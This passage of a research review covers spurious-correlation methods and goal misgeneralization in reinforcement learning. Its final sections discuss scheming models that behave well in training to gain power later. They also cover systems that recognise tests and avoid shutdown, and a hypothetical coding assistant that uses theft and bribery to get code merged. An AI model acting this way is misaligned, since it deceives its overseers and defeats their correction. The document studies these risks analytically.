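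Their Theorem 2.2 concerns a linear model trained in the standard way with very light weight decay, as the number of examples grows without limit and with ρ above 0.501. The model classifies all its training examples correctly, but what it does with new ones depends on ε:

- If σ shrinks to zero, the model has nothing with which to tell individual photographs apart. The probability that it predicts the true label y approaches 1.
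- If σ stays above zero, d is much larger than log n, and γ is much larger than σ√(d/m), where m = ρn is the number of usual examples, the model can memorize. The probability that it predicts a, the label the ground suggests, approaches 1.

The condition on d makes the random parts of different photographs nearly perpendicular, so the model can adjust its output on one photograph while barely affecting the others. The condition on γ makes the model learn the ground first. Without memorization, a spurious correlation does no lasting harm in this setting, because the model eventually has to use the animal to fit the exceptions.

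The theorem covers only linear models, and its memorization case does not independently support the account by Puli and colleagues, because the key inequality in its proof comes from their work. For deep networks, Bayat and colleagues estimated how much a network's confidence in a training picture's label depends on having trained on that picture. After standard training on Waterbirds, this dependence was greater for birds on mismatched backgrounds than for the others. The theory predicts this, but rare examples might well show greater dependence for other reasons.

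Memorization does not always hurt. In a regression task with noisy target values, a model with weak example-specific features learned the true curve and used those features only to fit the noise, which did little damage to its predictions. When the example-specific features were stronger, the model learned the curve only partially. Without any such features, it could fit the noise only by bending the curve, and it failed badly on new data.

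### Memorization-aware training

Bayat and colleagues propose a loss that uses the XRM twins without sorting examples into groups:

L = (1/n) Σ ℓ(softmax(f(xᵢ) + log p̄(·|xᵢ)), yᵢ)

Here softmax turns raw outputs into probabilities, and p̄ is the held-out twin's prediction, adjusted to reflect how often each prediction matches the true label. Memorization-aware training (MAT) adds the logarithm of p̄ to the new network's outputs only during training.

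Suppose the twins classify animals only by the ground, which gives the right answer 95 percent of the time. For a cow on grass, p̄ gives "cow" a probability of 0.95, which adds log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, to the margin. For a cow on a beach, it subtracts the same amount. If the new network's own outputs are still zero, the cow on grass has a pull of 0.05 and the cow on the beach a pull of 0.95. Among 100 animals, the 95 on their usual ground and the 5 exceptions therefore have the same total pull. Their effects on the weight for the ground cancel, while their effects on the weight for the animal add up, so the network learns to use the animal rather than the ground.

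In a small linear problem, Bayat and colleagues found that reweighting examples changed only the path training took to the max-margin solution, while shifting the outputs led to a different solution. But the shift in that demonstration grew with the model's weights. The shift in the loss above stays fixed, so its influence should fade as the network's outputs grow, and MAT does use early stopping.

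| Worst-group accuracy (%) | GroupDRO, class labels only | GroupDRO, human groups | GroupDRO, XRM groups | MAT, no human group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 67.3 | 86.5 | 88.1 | 88.1 |
| CelebA | 68.4 | 88.3 | 89.1 | 89.9 |
| MultiNLI | 68.6 | 73.4 | 72.1 | 73.0 |
| CivilComments | 66.6 | 73.8 | 72.2 | 68.1 |

MAT matched or slightly exceeded XRM with GroupDRO on three datasets but fell four points behind on CivilComments, where it barely improved on standard training's 67.2 percent. The weakness there seems to come from model selection. With human group labels only in the validation set, MAT reached 74.0 percent, slightly more than GroupDRO with human labels in both the training and validation sets. Idrissi and colleagues had found the same dependence on validation labels.

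### Benchmarks that disagree

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) found that a high score on one benchmark often does not predict a high score on another, although these comparisons assume that it does. Bouchacourt also co-wrote the XRM paper. In published results for a range of methods, retraining the last layer came first on Waterbirds and second to last on NICO++, another image benchmark. Scores on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated.

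Bell and colleagues set three requirements for a useful benchmark. Standard training should do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and the benchmark should agree with others that pose a similar problem. To judge similarity, they train one model in the standard way and another with extra weight on small groups, then compare how well each predicts the worst group:

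K = log [P(worst group | reweighted model) / P(worst group | standard model)]

A high K means the spurious correlation accounts for much of the task's difficulty. K is 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds, but −0.47 for NICO++, whose difficulty apparently has other causes. That would explain why methods designed for Waterbirds do not excel on NICO++.

ImageNetBG, which tests reliance on image backgrounds, met none of the requirements. MultiNLI met the first two but did not agree with similar benchmarks. Removing MultiNLI changes the XRM comparison little, with GroupDRO then averaging 83.1 percent with XRM's groups and 82.9 percent with human-labeled ones. Removing it matters more for data balancing, because GroupDRO's advantage over subsampling depended on that dataset.

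Bell and colleagues recommend choosing the method that does best on the valid benchmark whose K is closest to the K of one's own data. In five of eight trials, this worked better than relying on an overall average. But calculating K requires group labels, so the advice is of little use to people who need XRM because they have no such labels. Bell and colleagues also object to CelebA because it records gender as a binary attribute assigned by outside annotators, and they say nobody should use it as a benchmark.

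### Identical data, opposite intentions

XRM also has a more basic limit that better benchmarks would not remove, which is that it assumes the feature a network learns fastest is the spurious one. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this assumption with four versions of Colored MNIST. In two of them, color predicts the training label better than shape does, and in the other two, shape predicts it better. The versions within each pair have identical pooled training data and differ only in which feature the designer intends the network to use, and therefore in which feature still predicts the label in the test.

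| Better predictor in training | Intended feature | Standard training | XRM with GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color | Shape | 37% | 71% |
| Color | Color | 85% | 57% |
| Shape | Shape | 67% | 82% |
| Shape | Color | 75% | 40% |

XRM succeeds when the designer wants the model to use shape but fails when the designer wants it to use color. No improvement to the algorithm could fix this in general. Both versions of a pair contain the same data, so a method that learns to follow shape in one will also follow it in the other, where shape is misleading. Pezeshki and colleagues cite a general result by Lin and colleagues from 2022 that learning the stable feature without environment labels requires further assumptions. They compare the problem to causal inference, where different causal structures can produce the same observations.

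Mistakes on held-out examples are ambiguous in the same way. Like XRM, CrossSplit (Kim et al., 2023) trains two networks on separate halves of the data and looks for each network's confident mistakes on the half it wasn't trained on. CrossSplit treats these mistakes as signs of wrong labels and corrects the labels, whereas XRM treats them as signs that the network relies on a spurious feature, and GroupDRO then gives those examples more weight. If a network confidently classifies a picture of a waterbird on land as a landbird, either it used the background instead of the bird or the picture is mislabeled. Deciding which requires knowledge of the task beyond the pattern of mistakes.

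## From learned features to learned goals

Rewards, like training data, can fit two opposite intentions. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to earn more reward. If pursuing either of two goals earns the same reward throughout training, the agent can't learn from the reward which goal its designers meant.

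*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) starts from this ambiguity. A failure counts as goal misgeneralization only if the system's behavior fits some other goal and the system could still do the intended task in the new conditions with a little tuning. A system that breaks down or acts at random has lost its capabilities, which is a different and usually less harmful failure. The definition doesn't require the system to represent a goal internally.

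| Task | Intended goal | Goal that fits the behavior | New condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored spheres | Visit them in the right order | Follow the partner | The partner takes a wrong order |
| Apples and monsters | Collect apples, avoid monsters | Collect apples and shields | No monsters are left |
| Woodcutting | Cut trees sustainably | Cut trees as fast as possible | The agent is good enough to use up the trees |
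| Arithmetic by a language model | Ask only for unknown values | Always ask something first | There are no unknown values |

In the sphere task, the agent trained alongside a bot that knew the right order, and it learned to follow the bot. When the researchers substituted a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it too and did far worse than a random policy, although it could observe its own penalties. They offer a fifth example only tentatively, in which the language model InstructGPT gave advice on stealing from a grocery store, possibly because its training had rewarded informative answers to harmless questions. But its human raters had instructions to put helpfulness first, so the training signal itself may have favored such answers.

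Gradient starvation cannot be a general explanation of these failures. In the arithmetic task, the language model Gopher was given ten worked examples in its prompt, each with two unknowns, and its parameters were not updated on them. When given 6 + 2 to evaluate, it output a question asking for the value of 6. Rohin Shah and colleagues also describe an imaginary flight-booking assistant that has no neural network and simply searches for preferences that fit a customer's past choices. It can infer that a customer likes expensive night flights when the customer dislikes them. Goal misgeneralization requires only that several goals fit the training data. This account doesn't predict which of those goals a system will learn, but a theory of feature learning might help do so.

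### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on varied levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

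An agent that ignores the coin will often hit it by accident. In the replication *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13 percent of the test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent. The difference may only reflect greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava. When Rohin Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible in another replication, the agent's reward hardly changed.

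Placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the behavior of Langosco's agents. This result is hard to reconcile with any explanation that relies on a weak training signal. An agent that always runs right and never dies collects the coin in the other 98 percent of levels and by accident in perhaps half of the rest, so it already earns about 99 percent of the available reward. The remaining 1 percent was apparently enough for the agent to learn about the coin.

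If the coin is always at the end, an agent gets no extra reward for pursuing the coin rather than the end. Gradient starvation could explain why the agent learned only one of the two, but the ambiguity alone explains why it might learn the wrong one. A maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues is more informative. They trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in the upper right corner, then widened the region where the cheese could appear. The agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, even though location no longer predicted exactly where the cheese was. Harshay Shah's classifiers had likewise relied on a simple feature that was sometimes wrong.

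### Yellow, or red plus green

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow line and then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, apparently preferring color to shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the task in a smaller maze, where training took 40 minutes instead of 40 hours, and trained more than 1,000 agents.

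They first trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels. Most preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as before. But when the line was green, many chose the line and others chose the gem. The likely reason is that computers store images in separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent could learn to find the yellow line through either channel. An agent that relied on the red channel would see a yellow gem but not a green line. The apparent preference for color or shape was largely an arbitrary choice of channel.

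On a black background, an agent's preference for green over red lines accounted for only 56 percent of the variation in how strongly it preferred the yellow gem to the red line. There were also rare exceptions. Of 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A theory that ranks features by strength is least informative about such near ties, where the seed alone can change the outcome.

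### The argument from gradient starvation

Some writers on AI alignment have used gradient starvation to explain how unintended goals arise. They argue that early in training, a system has no concept of what its designers want and can respond only to simple patterns that accompany reward. Gradient descent favors whatever improves performance immediately, so it builds rules of behavior around those patterns. By the time the system can represent the intended goal, these rules already earn most of the reward, so acting on that goal would add less than getting better at planning. The system's planning therefore develops to serve the old rules, which gradually become its goals.

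Alex Turner's essay *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* uses the same mechanism to reach a hopeful conclusion. Turner imagines training an AI to value diamonds. Pretraining on a large body of data gives the AI the concept of a diamond. It is then rewarded early on for approaching diamonds and penalized for approaching other objects, which ties its behavior to that concept. Because acting on the concept reliably earns reward, the concept starves the stranger ones that might later have replaced it. Turner offers this as a plausible story with many invented details, but it shows that starvation favors whichever goal comes first. An argument that the first goal will be the wrong one also needs a premise about what systems learn early.

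### Agents that produce their own data

The starvation theorem concerns a classifier with a fixed set of labeled examples. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) point out in *You Are What You Eat* that an agent's actions, by contrast, determine what it sees next. This feedback can correct a bad goal. In the woodcutting task, trees grow back more slowly when few are left. The agent learned to cut trees, cut down nearly all of them, and earned almost nothing for a long period. It then learned restraint from the examples its own mistake had produced. But when Rohin Shah and colleagues changed the rules so that trees could not return once all were gone, the agent never recovered.

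There is also evidence that agents show something like gradient starvation. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object of a particular color and shape in a maze. They then trained most of the agents on a second object and tested all 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects. When the second object shared a feature with the first, agents came to value the second object's other feature much less than they otherwise would have. They cite Pezeshki and colleagues and say the result is consistent with gradient starvation, but also with other known effects, such as networks' declining ability to learn new tasks.

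Their mathematical model makes the resemblance more precise. The value v of an object is the sum of the values the agent attaches to its features, and the agent pursues the object with probability σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). Each training step changes the feature values in proportion to

(1 − τv) · σ(v) · (1 − σ(v))

where τ is a constant that keeps the agent from becoming completely certain. The last factor equals 1/(1 + e^v), the same expression as a photograph's pull on a classifier. It depends on the total value of the object, so a feature the agent already values slows the learning of all the others.

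Suppose all features are equally easy to learn. Training on red crosses continues until v reaches 1/τ, with "red" and "cross" each supplying half. If the agent then trains on red diamonds, "red" already supplies half of the required value. "Red" and "diamond" contribute equally to the other half, so "diamond" ends up supplying a quarter of 1/τ. If the agent had trained on red diamonds alone, "diamond" would have supplied half.

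The model describes behavior, however, and doesn't show that gradients inside the network follow the same equation. A version that ignored the order of the training stages predicted the agents' choices almost as well, so order seems to matter less than the alignment argument requires. Shape also tended to matter more than color in these mazes. Brown and Young used one seed per agent. The results of Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest this is a real limitation, although the large number of similar agents partly makes up for it.

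### Choosing the levels that expose a proxy

If starvation or rarity leaves too little signal, designers can change what the agent trains on. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study training levels in which pursuing the proxy reduces reward. Let α be the share of such levels, and let ε be how far average reward can fall below the best possible average and still be tolerated in training, with total reward scaled between 0 and 1. They prove that if α is no larger than ε, some policy passes training and still pursues the proxy afterward. The proof does not assume a preference for simple features, so the same failure can occur without one.

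Their remedy uses regret, the gap between the best possible reward in a level θ and what the policy π earns there:

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

An adversary searches for levels with high regret, and the agent trains on those. The method resembles GroupDRO, with levels in place of groups and regret in place of loss. Using regret rather than low reward keeps the adversary from concentrating on unsolvable levels. In theory, a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum also earns within ε of the best possible reward under any mix of the available levels.

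In a maze where the cheese was usually in the corner, ordinary training failed until about 10 percent of levels had the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods succeeded at 1 percent, and some at lower shares. The results were worse in a task with keys and chests, where the most flexible adversary underperformed ordinary training when it had to estimate the best possible reward from the agent's own past successes. When the researchers supplied the true maximum, the adversary worked at every nonzero share they tested.

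Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare goal misgeneralization to shortcut learning and cite Geirhos and colleagues. They do not cite Pezeshki's work, so the link to gradient starvation is only an analogy. Their method also requires that designers can produce the revealing levels and reward the agent correctly in them. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) treats the choice of data as part of the objective, along with the loss function. On that view, a CoinRun designer who always puts the coin at the end has specified the wrong objective, even though the reward is correct.

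### Using a feature and pursuing a goal

A network can respond to a feature without wanting anything, which is probably the most serious weakness in the argument. Rohin Shah and colleagues avoid this problem by defining goals through behavior, and say that even spurious correlations in image classification can be viewed as goal misgeneralization. Under their definition, a pneumonia classifier that recognizes hospitals has the "goal" of detecting the hospital. This makes the step from features to goals easy, but knowing a system's "goal" in this sense is little help in predicting what the system would do to achieve it.

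Langosco and colleagues set a stricter test. They compare two explanations for a sequence of actions, an agent pursuing some reward and a fixed rule without a goal. In a small grid world, a policy that went to the goal's old position was almost certainly an agent by this test, while a policy that got stuck when the starting position changed had only a 7 percent probability of being one. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

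Even a competent agent may not have one consistent goal. The CoinRun agent consists of an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic had learned to value the wall at the end of the level, and gave high estimates there whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just before it, but the actor had learned to move right and ran through the wall in all 114 cases.

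Consistent behavior may be enough to cause harm, whatever produces it. For 89.7 percent of held-out pairs, Brown and Young found that a single score per object correctly predicted which one an agent would choose more often, although nothing in training required consistent preferences. But a stable preference among objects in a maze is very different from a plan to acquire power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that even a system that slightly overvalued situations in which people drink green tea would count as misaligned. Showing that a system has learned an unintended goal therefore doesn't show that it will pursue that goal regardless of the consequences.

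### Goals that a model already understands

The argument assumes that a model learns the intended goal late. But a language model learns concepts such as honesty and helpfulness in pretraining, before it is rewarded for acting on them. Joe Carlsmith uses this point in the report *Scheming AIs* against a related argument, that training favors schemers because they can have simpler goals. A schemer is a model that behaves well in training in order to gain power later. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1 percent of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters, or a millionth of the model. A schemer would need to understand these concepts too, so it would save only the parameters needed to connect one of them to its behavior. Carlsmith thinks this saving is probably very small.

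This weakens the argument from simplicity more than the one from gradient starvation. A connection can be simple and still fail to form if it brings no extra reward. Classifiers that underuse core features are an example, though an encouraging one, since retraining the last layer could bring those features into use.

Pezeshki's work on alignment also deals with models that have already learned their features. He co-wrote the 2025 paper on activation steering, whose stated motivation is the alignment problem of getting language models to behave as desired. The paper doesn't address how training gives a model its goals, and Pezeshki has made no known public statement on that question.

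### When the intended goal is the easier one

A goal that is easy to learn isn't necessarily wrong. In the paired versions of Colored MNIST, the same preference for easily learned features helped or hurt depending on what the designer wanted, and Turner's story relies on the case where it helps. Expecting the preference to hurt in general requires believing that proxies are usually easier to learn than intended goals.

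Langosco and colleagues suggest that an agent might learn a proxy instead of the intended goal because the proxy may use simpler features and offer more frequent success. They trained an agent to open chests with keys in mazes that had twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Finding keys had been the hard part of the training task, and the agent succeeded at it more often than it was rewarded for opening a chest.

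Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that human values are complicated enough to leave room for simpler strategies that satisfy most of the training data. They support this with a result from Bayesian statistics, which weighs all possible parameter settings by how well they explain the data. Let the simple solution have an extra loss of Δℓ per example, and let Δλ be the amount by which the intended solution is more complex. To a first approximation, the simple solution is more probable as long as the number of examples n satisfies

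n / log n < Δλ / Δℓ

If Δℓ is 0.01 and Δλ is 50, the simple solution remains more probable up to about 55,000 examples, even though the intended one fits the data better. Beyond that, the intended solution becomes more probable. Under strict starvation, more data of the same kind might not help, because the proxy would remove the signal from the new examples too. The Bayesian result doesn't directly describe gradient descent, although experiments on small transformers found a similar progression from simple to complex solutions.

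Whether the intended goal is harder for a particular model to learn is an empirical question. Carlsmith observes that if models more easily adopt concepts prominent in training as goals, the intended goal also becomes easier to adopt, since it comes up constantly in training.

### Good behavior for the wrong reason

Rohin Shah and colleagues compare two knowledgeable AI systems that behave identically in training. One does its task as intended. The other has an undesired goal but knows that its developers may shut it down if it behaves badly.

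Gradient starvation doesn't explain why the second system keeps its goal. A starved classifier ignores the core feature, whereas this system makes full use of its knowledge of what the designers want, so it makes no mistakes that training could correct. Levels that separate the proxy from the intended goal may not help either, because the system could recognize the test and behave well.

Starvation might still explain where the undesired goal came from. Rohin Shah and colleagues imagine a programming assistant that has learned to get people to click "merge" on its code. At first, the best way to do that is to write useful code. Once the assistant understands its own situation, it finds that theft and bribery work better. They call the details of the story quite implausible, but they know of no technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe. The assistant could have learned its goal as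 an early proxy, and its strategic behavior would then protect that goal from further training. Once a model behaves strategically, Shah and colleagues suggest examining its internal computation or using other models to evaluate it, since a system that deceives its overseers must in some sense know that its behavior is unwanted.
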